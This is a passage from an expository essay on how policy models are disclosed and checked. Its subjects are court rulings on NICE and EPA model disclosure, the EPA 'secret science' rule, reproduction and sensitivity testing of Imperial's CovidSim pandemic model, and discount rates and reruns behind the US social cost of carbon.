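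*Health technology appraisal and the courts*, an article by the legal scholar Keith Syrett (2010), reports that, as a result, NICE had to disclose the model to all consultees and consider their comments. Syrett also describes a limit that a court set later in 2009. Bristol-Myers Squibb had submitted its own model of an arthritis drug, and NICE modified it without releasing the modified version. The court held that this was fair because the company had written the original and could run it with other assumptions. On this reading, consultees have a right to be able to test the model, and a company that can already do so has no right to further disclosure.

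All these rulings serve the people whom NICE has invited to take part. Syrett notes that the judges valued transparency mainly for helping stakeholders participate, and much less for helping the public understand how the health service sets limits. Servier required only reasons that a "technically informed reader" could follow. A woman with osteoporosis who wants to know why her doctor won't prescribe a drug is not a consultee, so Eisai gives her no right to the spreadsheet.

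### An American court and a coal model

American law took a different approach in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit's ruling on EPA's electricity model. The agency had set a standard that let new power stations remove as little as 70 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from their emissions if they burned low-sulphur coal. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted 90 per cent removal at every new station. EPA defended its choice with the model, which projected that national emissions in 1995 would be about the same under either rule, roughly 20.6 million tons, but that EPA's rule would cost half a billion dollars a year less.

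Judge Patricia Wald called such models "at best imperfect and subject to manipulation" and noted that a slight change in a key assumption can drastically alter the results. She still allowed EPA to use one, because the law required the agency to weigh so many effects that it could hardly manage without a model. But the agency must disclose the model's assumptions and data to the public, consider the comments it receives, admit uncertainty where it exists and remain responsible for the policy. Wald called these requirements safety valves.

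EPA had published the model's main assumptions and invited comment on them. When the Sierra Club objected that the model assumed too low an oil price and too much growth in nuclear power, EPA ran it again. Higher oil prices alone made no significant difference, but combined with less nuclear power they reversed one result, and the 90 per cent rule now gave lower national emissions, by 100,000 tons. EPA put the extra cost at $1.8 billion, or $18,000 for each additional ton. The standard it had chosen cost about $1,160 for each ton it removed. The court upheld that standard.

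Costle requires more than Eisai in some ways, because everybody can see the assumptions and data, and the agency has to answer objections in public. But Wald's list does not include a working copy of the model, and the Sierra Club depended on EPA to run the tests it wanted. EPA ran them, and the reversal appeared only when somebody changed two assumptions at once. An objector who has to request each run will find such combinations only with good guesses or an agency as willing as EPA was. An agency can provide both Costle's remedy, which suits a large audience with a few objections to the main assumptions, and Eisai's, which suits a small number of experts who want to search the model thoroughly.

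### Secrets, patients, cheats and costs

Rawlins's argument for trade secrets is strongest when the owner can simply walk away. Kanis needed nothing from NICE, and would not have supplied his equations without the promise. A company that is selling a risk score to a government wants something in return, and the buyer can make disclosure a condition of the sale. If public money pays for the model, as in Eisai, the buyer can write disclosure into the contract from the start. There remain cases in which the secret really is the product, and copying it would destroy its value. Holman's solution, disclosure to named people for one purpose, fits them reasonably well. (Whether a trade secret should prevail over the rights of a person whom the model scores raises further issues.)

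Patient privacy mostly concerns the data, not the model. Publishing the coefficients of a fracture equation doesn't reveal any patient's information. To check the coefficients, though, an outsider needs the patients' records, and removing the names may not be enough, because an age, a postcode and a date of death can identify someone. A vetted reviewer can check the records without making them public. In the 1990s critics demanded the data from the Harvard Six Cities study, which had linked fine-particle air pollution to earlier death and whose participants had been promised confidentiality. The researchers gave access to the Health Effects Institute, which EPA and the motor industry fund jointly. Its team independently reanalysed the records, without publishing the medical histories, and reported in 2000 that the original findings largely held.

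People may also use a published model to cheat it, and how serious this is depends on the inputs. If a city publishes a fraud score that counts missed appointments, claimants may start turning up, which is probably what the city wants. If the score counts changes of address, a dishonest claimant can stop reporting them. Inputs like this are a reason to withhold details from the public, but not from an auditor. A drug company can game an executable model by trying hundreds of combinations of assumptions and submitting the one that favours its product. Secrecy is a poor defence against this, because NICE has the model too and can run the unfavourable combinations. NICE can also ask the company how many runs it took to find the one it submitted, which is the question Barker wanted people to ask agencies.

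Disclosing a model involves much more than copying a file. Somebody has to document it, answer questions about it and deal with objections, some of them mistaken. Spending two or three months on this is reasonable for guidance that governs prescribing across a whole country, but it might not be for a small council's traffic forecast. Recipients also need time and expertise to use the model, which is easier to overlook. A drug company has economists who can run a spreadsheet, while a patients' charity may have none, so giving everyone the same file can tilt a consultation towards those with the staff to use it. An agency could reduce this imbalance by paying an independent analyst to run tests for any consultee who asks.

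### Openness as a weapon

Rawlins rejected the option of refusing all confidential evidence because it would harm patients. EPA adopted a milder version of it in the last days of the first Trump administration. The rule required EPA to give less weight to studies whose underlying data were not public, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Its full title was "Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions and Influential Scientific Information", and opponents called it the secret science rule. EPA proposed it in April 2018 and published it on 6 January 2021, effective immediately, according to the agency's timeline.

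The rule answered calls from conservatives and industry groups, according to E&E News' *Judge scraps Trump's 'secret science' rule*. They objected to regulation based on data that outsiders could not examine. That complaint is reasonable, and close to the one Servier made against NICE. But much of the evidence on air pollution comes from studies like Six Cities, which track illness and death among thousands of people who were promised privacy. The rule would have given such studies less weight even if nobody had found an error in them. Members of Congress who opposed the rule saw this as its purpose, according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Suzanne Bonamici, *Committee Members Celebrate Vacating of EPA Rule to Censor Science* (2021).

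The two court cases put the burden of secrecy on the agency responsible for it. NICE had to release its model, or make a proper effort to, and then reconsider. The EPA rule instead counted secrecy against the study, which put the burden on the people a stricter limit would have protected, even though they had no say over whether the data were public.

Environmental groups challenged the rule in the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana, in *Environmental Defense Fund v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2021). In late January, Chief Judge Brian Morris ruled that EPA had wrongly treated the rule as an internal procedure in order to bring it into force at once. He also expressed "significant doubt" that the agency had issued it properly. EPA, by then under the Biden administration, asked him to strike the rule down, arguing that it had never had the authority to make it. He did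 so on 1 February, 26 days after the rule was published. No court decided whether the rule was good policy. Michael Regan, the agency's new head, said in an EPA announcement that striking it down would let the agency use the best available science.

Trump returned to the subject on 23 May 2025 with an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which directs federal agencies to publish the data behind influential scientific information and the models used to produce it, including source code. It makes exceptions for privacy, national security and confidential business information. It also exempts the risk models that agencies use to choose targets for enforcement, a concession to the worry that people would game them. The White House science office issued guidance in June, and agencies including the National Institutes of Health published implementation plans in August.

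The order's disclosure provisions go further than either Costle or Eisai, since they cover code and call for disclosure to the public. Supporters, including the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, present the order as a return to ordinary good practice after a loss of public trust during the pandemic. Critics object less to publishing code than to the order's other provisions, which define acceptable science by a list of qualities, including reproducibility and falsifiability, and give a senior appointee in each agency the job of dealing with alleged violations. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter warning that political appointees could use this power to discard findings they disliked. A long study of one population, or a study of a single oil spill, is easy to discard as irreproducible because nobody can repeat it.

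The critics' fear is plausible, given the earlier rule, but the order's text alone doesn't show whether it is justified. The order's exceptions protect private data from publication, but they don't guarantee that an agency will give full weight to a study whose data stay private. A fair application would allow a vetted reanalysis, like that of the Six Cities study, to count as a check. It would also require agencies to publish the code behind rules their leaders favour as promptly as the code behind rules those leaders want to repeal.

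## Reproduction and replication, tested on the Imperial College pandemic model

Disclosure makes checks possible, but somebody still has to carry them out. In a reproduction, a checker runs the original code on the original data to see whether the published results come out again. In a replication, the checker writes new code or collects new data and looks for a consistent result. A result is robust if it survives reasonable changes to the inputs and assumptions, which is what a sensitivity analysis tests. (Some fields swap the first two words, so it is worth finding out which sense an author intends.)

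The exhaust equation shows how these checks differ. Suppose its owner meant to multiply by 0.1 but typed 0.01, and published 6 units of pollution where the equation gives 15. Anyone who reruns the program also gets 6, so the reproduction succeeds. Someone who writes a new program from the equation's description gets 15 and finds the error. But if the true figure for each unit of exhaust is 0.2, the replicator is wrong too, because the 0.1 came from the same description. A sensitivity analysis would show how much the answer depends on that figure, but not which value is right.

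CovidSim, the Imperial College London model behind the best-known projections of the pandemic, has been through all of these checks in public.

### A simulated Britain

CovidSim is an individual-based model: it tracks every simulated person separately, where simpler epidemic models only count how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, adapted it from a program for planning against influenza pandemics. A run goes roughly like this:

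1. The program fills a map of Britain with people, using data on population density, ages and household sizes. It adds schools in proportion to the local population, and workplaces at distances that match commuting data.
2. It infects some people from early January 2020 onwards. The modellers chose the rate of these first infections so that simulated deaths matched the deaths recorded by 14 March.
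3. Infectious people may then infect members of their household, people at their school or workplace, or others they meet at random, more often nearby than far away. With the modellers' settings, about a third of infections happen at home, a third in schools and workplaces and a third in the wider community.
4. Infected people recover, go into hospital or die, with probabilities that depend on age. The assumed risk of death rises from 0.002 per cent for children under ten to 9.3 per cent for people of 80 and over.
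5. A policy changes how many contacts people have. Under household quarantine, for example, half of the affected households comply for 14 days. Their contacts in the community fall by 75 per cent, and their contacts with each other double.

Chance decides each infection, so two runs with different random numbers produce two different epidemics.

### What Report 9 projected

Report 9 came out on 16 March 2020. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that each case would infect 2.4 others at the start, when nobody was immune, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They assumed that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die. If the government imposed no controls and nobody changed their behaviour, which they called unlikely, the model projected that 81 per cent of the population would catch the virus and that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

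A reader can get close to the British figure without the program. In the simplest epidemic model, the share z of people eventually infected satisfies z = 1 − exp(−R₀z), where R₀ is the reproduction number at the start. With R₀ at 2.4, z is about 0.88. In a population of 65 million with a fatality rate of 0.9 per cent, that gives about 515,000 deaths. The match is partly luck, since CovidSim projects fewer infections, but the size of the headline figure clearly did not depend on thousands of lines of code.

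The simulation was needed to estimate the effects of policies. Ferguson and colleagues compared mitigation, which slows an epidemic, with suppression, which pushes the reproduction number below 1. The best mitigation package combined isolation of cases, household quarantine and distancing by people over 70. It halved deaths to around 250,000, but patients would still have needed eight times the critical care beds available. Suppression added distancing by the whole population and the closure of schools and universities, with these measures switched on and off as intensive-care admissions rose and fell. With all the measures in use and R₀ at 2.4, deaths over two years were between 8,700 and 39,000, depending on how early the measures began. But distancing would have to be in force for more than two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived.

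The government ordered a lockdown a week later. Ferguson's team had not specifically modelled that lockdown, as Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) point out in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*.

### Withheld, cleaned up and released

The team did not publish its code with the report, so the model was at first secret, in the terms used earlier. Ferguson said he had written the code more than 13 years earlier, as thousands of undocumented lines in the programming language C. Critics later complained that it was a single file of some 15,000 lines, which would make it illegible to anybody but its author.

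Modellers also pressed their colleagues to publish code. On 1 May, *Science* printed *Call for transparency of COVID-19 models* (Barton, Alberti and colleagues, 2020), a letter from 31 signatories, many of them heads of modelling societies and research centres. The signatories urged everyone modelling the pandemic to publish their code quickly, because "many eyes" were needed to vet assumptions and algorithms, and wrote that withholding code for competitive reasons had no place in the crisis.

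By then Imperial was reworking the program with help from Microsoft, GitHub and volunteers coordinated by the Royal Society. *Accuracy of COVID modeling code* (Jones, 2020), posted to a system safety mailing list on 6 May, linked to the public repository. John Carmack, a video-game programmer who had helped with the clean-up, said the code had done better under automatic analysis than a lot of newer software. The bugs he found were mostly in parts of the program that were switched off or never reached.

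Outsiders received a reworked version of the program, and Rice and colleagues wrote in October that the original code had still not been released. The MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis, the Imperial unit that develops CovidSim, warned users of the new version that the documentation was sparse and that its staff, all working on the pandemic, could not offer support. Publication did not guarantee readers either. Jones remarked that he had not had much luck finding people to review earlier models.

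### Identical inputs, different outputs

The most damaging charge against CovidSim was that it produced different results from the same inputs. A simulation determines chance events using a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a programmer should be able to repeat a run exactly.

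Testers at Edinburgh University could not reproduce the Imperial model's results. When they switched on an option that loaded data tables faster, the projected deaths after 80 days changed by around 80,000, although the simulated country was the same. Imperial's developers replied that they knew of "some small non-determinisms" and had long considered them acceptable in a model that depends on chance.

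Optikos, a contributor to a newsgroup about the Ada programming language, quotes a programmer who attributes the difference to the option's effect on random numbers. A single extra draw shifts every later number in the sequence, so the rest of the simulated epidemic unfolds differently. This is an error, but it does not bias the average of many runs. The original program's results could also vary because it assigned people to schools and workplaces on several processor threads at once, and the assignments could depend on which thread finished first.

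The defence from averaging is sound in principle, but it doesn't quite cover Report 9, whose figures came from a single run. Rice and colleagues found that total deaths varied between runs by around 5 per cent and the date of the peak by around five days. That shift in timing may explain much of the gap of 80,000 deaths. While deaths are doubling every five days, an epidemic that starts five days earlier shows twice as many deaths on the same date, even if both end with similar totals.

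The critics still had a point, because when a program's results change from run to run for no known reason, a programmer can't easily tell whether an odd result is a bug or noise. The cleaned-up version gives identical results for the same seeds and number of threads.

### Running Report 9 again

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the model's released code on behalf of CODECHECK, an initiative whose reviewers run other researchers' programs and certify the results they can reproduce. CODECHECK (2020) issued the certificate on 29 May, more than ten weeks after Imperial's report. On 1 June, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon (2020) placed the files for recreating the report's tables in Imperial's archive under the title *CovidSim Report 9*.

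Eglen exactly reproduced the output that Ferguson had got from the new program. His results differed slightly from the tables in Report 9, with variations "mostly under 5%". Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* gives three reasons for these variations. The program had become deterministic, it used slightly different population data (an open dataset in place of a closed one), and each figure was now the average of ten runs. Neither comparison would have revealed an error that survived the clean-up.

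A team from Amsterdam, London and Poznań, which later carried out a sensitivity analysis of CovidSim, ran the original, unreleased version. The results matched Report 9 exactly, but only on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and they differed on a Linux machine. The team did not investigate why, because Imperial no longer supported that version.

Rice and colleagues, physicists at Edinburgh, got essentially the same tables as Report 9, then went further than Eglen by comparing the model with what had happened. They set the program's starting point so that about 15,600 people had died by 9 April, and compared the curves for different reproduction numbers with the recorded deaths. Values between 3.0 and 3.5 fitted best. These are above the range of 2.0 to 2.6 that Ferguson and colleagues had tried, and the fit also implied that the epidemic had begun earlier than Ferguson's team assumed.

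The program behind Report 9 could match the real epidemic, but not with the inputs presented to ministers. Those inputs understated how fast the virus spread, but this did not undermine the advice, because faster spread strengthens the case that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals. The good fit does not show that a reproduction number of 3.0 or 3.5 was correct, since Rice and colleagues acknowledge that changes to other inputs could have matched the data too. They also describe the model as "independently validated and verified", which overstates their work, because they reran the original program and then changed its inputs.

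The rerun was most useful for drawing attention to a result that Report 9 had printed in a table but not discussed. The three-measure mitigation package cuts deaths by 49 per cent, but by only about 30 per cent when schools and universities are also closed. From a baseline of 510,000 deaths, that leaves about 260,000 without the closures and 360,000 with them. Rice and colleagues explain that closures suppress the first wave, so fewer people become immune. When the measures end, infection spreads among the young and then reaches people over 70 who have stopped distancing.

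Rice and colleagues also noticed that the input file for this scenario did not close universities, although the report said that the policy left only a quarter of them open. Readers could not have learned this from the report alone. Rice and colleagues' own summary still refers to school and university closures. In October, when universities had become hot spots of infection, a scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, worried that people would take the statement about universities out of context.

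### Which inputs matter

CovidSim has 940 input parameters, and nobody can measure them all. The Amsterdam, London and Poznań team studied how much uncertainty about them affects the projected deaths. Many of the 940, such as those for vaccination, had no effect on a Covid simulation. With advice from Imperial's modellers, the researchers picked 60 that might matter and narrowed these to 19 after trial runs. They gave each of the 19 a range of plausible values and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

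Three parameters accounted for about half of the variation in projected deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before a sick person isolates, and how far distancing reduces contacts in the community. The last two describe how people behave under a policy, and there were few British data on that in March 2020.

The team measured the spread of the inputs and the projected deaths by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It averaged 0.195 for the inputs, and for the projected deaths it was 0.61 in the first scenario and 0.39 in the second. The program therefore multiplied the uncertainty by about three in the first scenario and two in the second. (The paper's summary gives this as up to 300 per cent.) In the first scenario, Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths. The 3,000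 runs averaged almost twice as many deaths as the program projected with its default inputs, and a few runs reached five or six times Report 9's figure.

The growth formula from the first section, exp(γ(R − 1)t), shows why suppression is sensitive to small changes in R. Setting γ to 1/6.5 per day matches Report 9's average of 6.5 days from one infection to the next. With that value, after 100 days there are about 22 times as many infections with R at 1.1 as with R at 0.9. Suppression holds R near 1, so a small misjudgement about distancing can determine whether the epidemic shrinks or grows.

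The factor of three does not apply to the 510,000 deaths. An unmitigated epidemic infects most people whatever the details, so its death toll depends mainly on the fatality rate. Report 9 gave a 95 per cent interval of 0.4 to 1.4 per cent for that rate, which by simple proportion implies about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths. Report 9 also tested whether the ranking of policies held when the reproduction number and the fatality rate changed, and found that it did within the ranges tried. That finding is more useful to a minister choosing between policies than a precise death toll.

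Even with 19 inputs varied, the simulated deaths in both scenarios were lower than the recorded deaths. The team had held the reproduction number fixed within each scenario, so the measured uncertainty did not reflect uncertainty about that number.

### A second program for the same model

Rerunning a program can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. To find one, someone has to write the program again, which a group of doctoral students at Oxford did with CovidSim as a training project. *Epidemiological Agent-Based Modelling Software (Epiabm)* (Gallagher, Bouros et al., 2022) describes their version, built in separate modules with tests for every part so that other researchers could read and change it. They compared the two programs on a simulated epidemic in Gibraltar, which has about 34,000 people, and reported strong agreement, with weekly cases peaking in mid-April in both.

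This is weaker support for Report 9 than it sounds. Gibraltar is about 2,000 times smaller than Britain, and the comparison was between graphs. The students took their default parameter values from CovidSim, so both programs would share any error in those values. The first release of Epiabm did not include interventions, so it could not test Report 9's projections about distancing or school closures, which were the part that required a simulation.

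Rewriting the program led the Oxford group to question a rule that the reruns had kept. When an infected person infects somebody at a distance, the program first picks a cell on the map and then a person within it. *EpiGeoPop* (Herriott, Capel and colleagues, 2023) reports that both CovidSim and the first version of Epiabm picked the cell by distance alone. If a village of 100 people and a town district of 1,000 are equally far away, each is equally likely to be chosen, so any one villager is ten times as likely to catch the virus this way as any one resident of the town district.

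Herriott and colleagues changed the rule so that a cell's chance also rises with its population, which gives both people the same risk. They ran Epiabm ten times with each rule on a simulated Luxembourg. With the new rule, the epidemic peaked 13 days earlier and 32 per cent higher. They did not rerun Report 9 with the change, so its effect on the British figures is unknown, but the Luxembourg runs show how much results can depend on a rule that no sensitivity analysis of the 940 parameters would test.

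### How many modellers share their code

CovidSim received far more scrutiny than most epidemic models. An assessment of 29 prominent Covid-19 models, including some that governments were using, against 27 transparency criteria found that most reported their uncertainty well, but about half did not share their code and a quarter did not give their equations. In a larger survey of 1,338 articles on infectious-disease modelling from 2019 and 2021, only 21.5 per cent shared code and 24.8 per cent shared data. These rates did not change much between the two years, although articles on Covid-19 were more likely than others to share code.

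Some groups had their work independently checked quickly. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine posted its paper on British lockdown measures on 1 April 2020, and Eglen (2020), in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-008*, had finished rerunning it by 9 April, though the computation alone took several days. This weakens the excuse that there was no time for such checks, at least for a team with fairly clean code. Imperial would have had to choose between tidying an old program and answering the government's next question, and it is hard to fault a team for choosing the second in late March. Had the code been kept tidy in earlier years, when the same program was used for influenza, Imperial would not have faced that choice.

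Posted code may still take work to run. Researchers who reran a published simulation of Covid-19 among laboratory staff recovered all nine results they sought, but they needed more than 12 hours and had to work out which software versions to use. Posting code can also help researchers in other fields years later. *An agent-based modelling approach to investigate the impact of gender on tuberculosis* (2026) adapts Epiabm, and through it the design of CovidSim, to study how tuberculosis spreads in Uganda. This reuse would not have been possible if the code had remained a private file of 15,000 lines.

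### What a passed reproduction leaves unproved

Eglen did not review the epidemiology in the Imperial model, as the University of Cambridge noted when it announced his result. Chawla (2020), in *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts*, a news article in *Nature*, also cautions that the successful test was not a review of scientific accuracy. Newspapers and politicians had been arguing about whether the model was right, but the certificate showed only that the computation could be repeated. It did not test assumptions such as how many households would comply with quarantine.

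Another Imperial model estimated how much lockdowns and other measures had reduced infections in European countries. Eglen (2020), in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011*, found it straightforward to reproduce because the modellers had provided all their code and a ready-made computing environment. After *Nature* published the paper, Swedish researchers argued in the same journal that the model had fundamental shortcomings and could not support its published conclusions, according to Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed*. Both findings can be true, because reproducing a model's results doesn't test whether the model is sound. The open code probably helped the Swedish critics by letting them examine the model directly.

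Comparing a projection with events can sometimes settle questions that rerunning the model can't. The projection of 510,000 deaths can't be tested this way because it assumed that neither the government nor the public would change course, and both did. The finding about school closures also depended on a condition. Rice and colleagues reproduced the finding and stated clearly that the extra deaths would occur if no effective vaccine arrived. Their paper came out in October 2020, two months before Britain began vaccinating.

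## Hidden value judgements in climate economics

Nobody can check the social cost of carbon against events, as epidemiologists can check a model against an epidemic, because the estimate covers damage up to the year 2300. It also depends on how much a loss in 2200 should matter to people alive today. The economist William Nordhaus published DICE, the best-known model behind such estimates, in 1992, and anyone can download and run a recent version. Two people can still get very different carbon prices from the same equations because they enter different values for how much future losses matter. This buried judgement makes the model opaque even though it is fully disclosed.

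Economists call two kinds of model "integrated assessment models". Damage-pricing models, such as DICE, compare the cost of cutting emissions with the money value of the climate damage avoided, and governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon. Energy-system models, such as MESSAGE and REMIND, describe power stations, vehicles, farms and forests in much more detail. Their users typically set a limit on warming and look for the cheapest way to meet it, so they need no estimate of damage. Most of the emissions scenarios in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) come from energy-system models.

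### The damage from one tonne

To find the social cost of carbon, a modeller runs the model twice, once with an expected path of emissions and once with a small extra pulse in a single year, and compares the damage in every later year. If Dₜ is the extra damage per tonne after t years and r is the discount rate, then

social cost of carbon = D₀ + D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + … + Dₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ + …

The D terms come from a damage function, which converts warming into lost money. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai 2025) gives the share of world output that remains at T degrees of warming in the 2016 version of DICE as 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²). If π₁ is zero and π₂ is 0.0025, values chosen here for illustration, the world loses 2.2 per cent of its output at 3 degrees and 8.3 per cent at 6 degrees. Martin Weitzman thought losses this low were implausible at such high warming and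 proposed adding a term with a high exponent, which raises the loss at 6 degrees to half of all output. The two curves are nearly the same at the warming experienced so far, so today's data can't show which is right, but Weitzman's gives a much higher social cost of carbon.

Another value judgement in DICE has no symbol in its equations. The model treats the world as one economy, so a dollar lost by a Bangladeshi farmer counts exactly as much as a dollar lost by a Swiss banker. Other influential choices seem purely technical. Early versions of DICE used ten-year time steps, and Cai and two co-authors found that this alone could make the recommended carbon tax up to 50 per cent higher than yearly steps would.

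The discount rate is the value judgement that most affects estimates of climate damage. At a rate of 2 per cent, 1,000 dollars of damage in 100 years has a value today of 1,000/1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 138 dollars. At 3 per cent it is 52 dollars, and at 7 per cent it is 1.15 dollars. An official who uses 7 per cent has in effect decided that it isn't worth spending two dollars now to prevent 1,000 dollars of harm a century away.

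Economists often build the rate from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

Economists often calculate the discount rate r, which converts future damage into its value today, as ρ + ηg. In this formula, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and ρ is how much less a person's welfare counts each year merely because it comes later. Only g is a forecast. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, argued on ethical grounds for a ρ of about 0.1 per cent a year, while the DICE model uses about 1.5 per cent. After a century, a person's welfare keeps about 90 per cent of its present weight with Stern's ρ and 22 per cent with DICE's. If consumption per person grows by 2 per cent a year, Stern's ρ with an η of 1 makes r 2.1 per cent, and 1,000 dollars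 of damage a century from now is worth 125 dollars today. The 2016 DICE values (a ρ of 1.5 per cent and an η of 1.45) make r 4.4 per cent and the same damage worth 13 dollars.

Some economists prefer to base the discount rate on market returns. In *Calculating the “Social Cost of Carbon” with the GIVE Model*, a report from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Frei, Dayaratna and Gae (2025) argue that cutting emissions is an investment, which society should make only if it returns at least as much as the alternatives. New York shares have returned 7 per cent a year after inflation for two centuries. On this view, a rate that is too low would hurt future people by diverting money from investments that would have served them better. The argument depends on somebody making the better investment and passing the proceeds on to the people harmed by climate change. Shares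 also return more because they are risky, so 7 per cent is a doubtful guide to the return society should demand from a measure that reduces risk.

Economists disagree about which discount rate to use. In a survey of experts that Cai cites, the median was 2 per cent and the mean 2.27, with a standard deviation of 1.62. A rate of 2 per cent is in the middle of professional opinion, but a government that chose 3 per cent would not be an outlier.

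### The American figure since 2010

EPA began pricing carbon dioxide in its analyses after a federal court ruling on fuel-economy standards in 2008. The following year the Obama administration set up an interagency working group to produce one set of estimates for all agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) records what happened to them:

| Year | Dollars per tonne | Discount rate | Damage counted |
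|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50, for a tonne emitted in 2030 (2007 dollars) | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| 2019 | 1 to 8 (2016 dollars) | 7% and 3% | United States only |
| 2021 | 89, for a tonne emitted in 2030 (2020 dollars) | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| 2023 | 140 to 380, for a tonne emitted in 2030 (2020 dollars) | 2.5% to 1.5% | Worldwide |
| 2025 | No official figure | | |

The US estimate of the social cost of carbon fell to single digits under the first Trump administration for reasons that had almost nothing to do with climate science. EPA used similar models and assumptions but counted only damage inside the United States and applied a discount rate of 7 per cent as well as 3 per cent. Both choices followed White House guidance from 2003. Supporters of a domestic count say that American rules should serve Americans, and doubt that other countries will match American cuts. Supporters of a global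 count reply that damage abroad also affects Americans, and that the United States gains when other countries count the harm their emissions do to it.

In 2021 the Biden administration went back to counting worldwide damage and dropped the 7 per cent discount rate. Its figure was 39 dollars higher than the one from 2010, and inflation explains only about 11 dollars of the difference. Most of the rest came from newer versions of the models, which the working group had adopted since then.

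In 2023 EPA changed the models and the discount rates together. It followed much of the 2017 advice from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, including to find a better way of discounting over long periods. The table shows roughly how much each change mattered. At a rate of 2.5 per cent, the new models and discounting method raised the figure from 89 to 140 dollars. Lowering the rate to 1.5 per cent raised it further, to 380 dollars. EPA's central figure, 190 dollars for a tonne emitted in 2020, used 2 per cent.

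President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In May the White House's acting head of regulation, Jeffrey Clark, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) that the government no longer kept a uniform estimate. He told them to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and not to put a money value on them even when a court makes them count the tonnes emitted. Clark expected exceptions to be "few to none", and any agency that had to produce a figure would go back to the 2003 guidance.

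EPA soon applied the policy to its largest climate rules. In February 2026 it repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with the vehicle standards that depended on it. Its analysis of the repeal assigned no monetary value to the extra emissions. Guillén and Chemnick (2026) point out in *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* that, even without that cost, EPA's main table showed 1.3 trillion dollars in savings and almost 1.5 trillion in costs, mostly for fuel and maintenance. EPA found a net saving, of almost 800 billion dollars, only when it left out fuel purchases after the first two and a half years.

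The repeal is being challenged in court, and the law firm Davis Polk expects the litigation to reach the Supreme Court. EPA has since repealed most of its carbon standards for power plants too, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, has sued over that as well. The social cost of carbon is still used outside the federal government. State governments have used it in their own rules, and in October 2026 *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (Pope, 2026) reported that Virginia's governor had included it in a new energy plan.

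### The Heritage Foundation's reruns

EPA's 2023 figure combined three sources. GIVE, whose construction economists at the research institute Resources for the Future led, adds up damage to health, energy use, farming and coasts. DSCIM, from the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab, covers the same four areas and the productivity of workers. The third was a statistical summary of published damage estimates. Heritage's analysts obtained the first two and ran them with other assumptions, reporting on DSCIM in Gae and Dayaratna's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2025). These are their average results for a tonne emitted in 2030, at EPA's central rate of 2 per cent:

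| Assumptions | GIVE | DSCIM |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's own | $219 | $233 |
| Damage counted for about 150 years, not 300 | $127 | $81 |
| Climate sensitivity from Nic Lewis (2022) | $195 | $97 |
| Climate sensitivity from John Christy and Richard McNider (2017) | $80 | $18 |

Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The EPA's distribution for it had a median of 2.95 degrees, and both alternatives are lower.

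Using EPA's assumptions, Frei and colleagues got the same figures that EPA had published, which counts as a successful reproduction by the standards applied to CovidSim. The two sides therefore disagree only about the inputs, not the arithmetic. Heritage's analysts conclude that the Biden administration picked assumptions to justify rules it already wanted, and that no regulator should use such models.

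Each row of the table raises a different kind of question. Climate sensitivity is a factual question, though the answer is uncertain. The IPCC's best estimate is 3 degrees, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4, so EPA's median is close to the centre of the evidence. Heritage's analysts argue that climate models have projected more warming than thermometers have recorded, and that sensitivity is therefore probably towards the low end. That is a good reason to test lower values, but a weak reason to replace a broad assessment with either of two individual studies.

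The shorter horizon is harder to classify. Frei and colleagues argue correctly that nobody can forecast the economy of 2250, but a model that stops after 150 years treats later damage as zero rather than uncertain. That choice removes 42 per cent of GIVE's figure and 65 per cent of DSCIM's.

GIVE and DSCIM agree to within 14 dollars on EPA's settings, but when they are rerun with Christy and McNider's sensitivity, one model's estimate is more than four times the other's. EPA's averages did not show this gap. The models' agreement on EPA's settings is therefore little evidence of how well either describes damage in a cooler future.

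Frei and colleagues also criticise EPA for reporting the average of GIVE's 10,000 runs, 219 dollars, without the median, 184 dollars. A few runs with extreme warming pull the average up. If nine runs give 100 dollars and one gives 1,100, the median is 100 and the average is 200. The average is the right figure for deciding how much to pay to avoid the whole range of outcomes, just as a fire insurer has to base premiums on the average loss, because the median house doesn't burn down. But a reader who sees only the average cannot tell how much of it comes from unlikely disasters, and EPA could have printed both.

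The evidence that the estimates are sensitive to their assumptions is stronger than the case that they were cherry-picked. When Frei and colleagues ran GIVE with a constant 2 per cent discount rate, as in the older method, the estimated damage from a tonne emitted in 2020 was 697 dollars. An administration that wanted the largest possible number would have kept that method.

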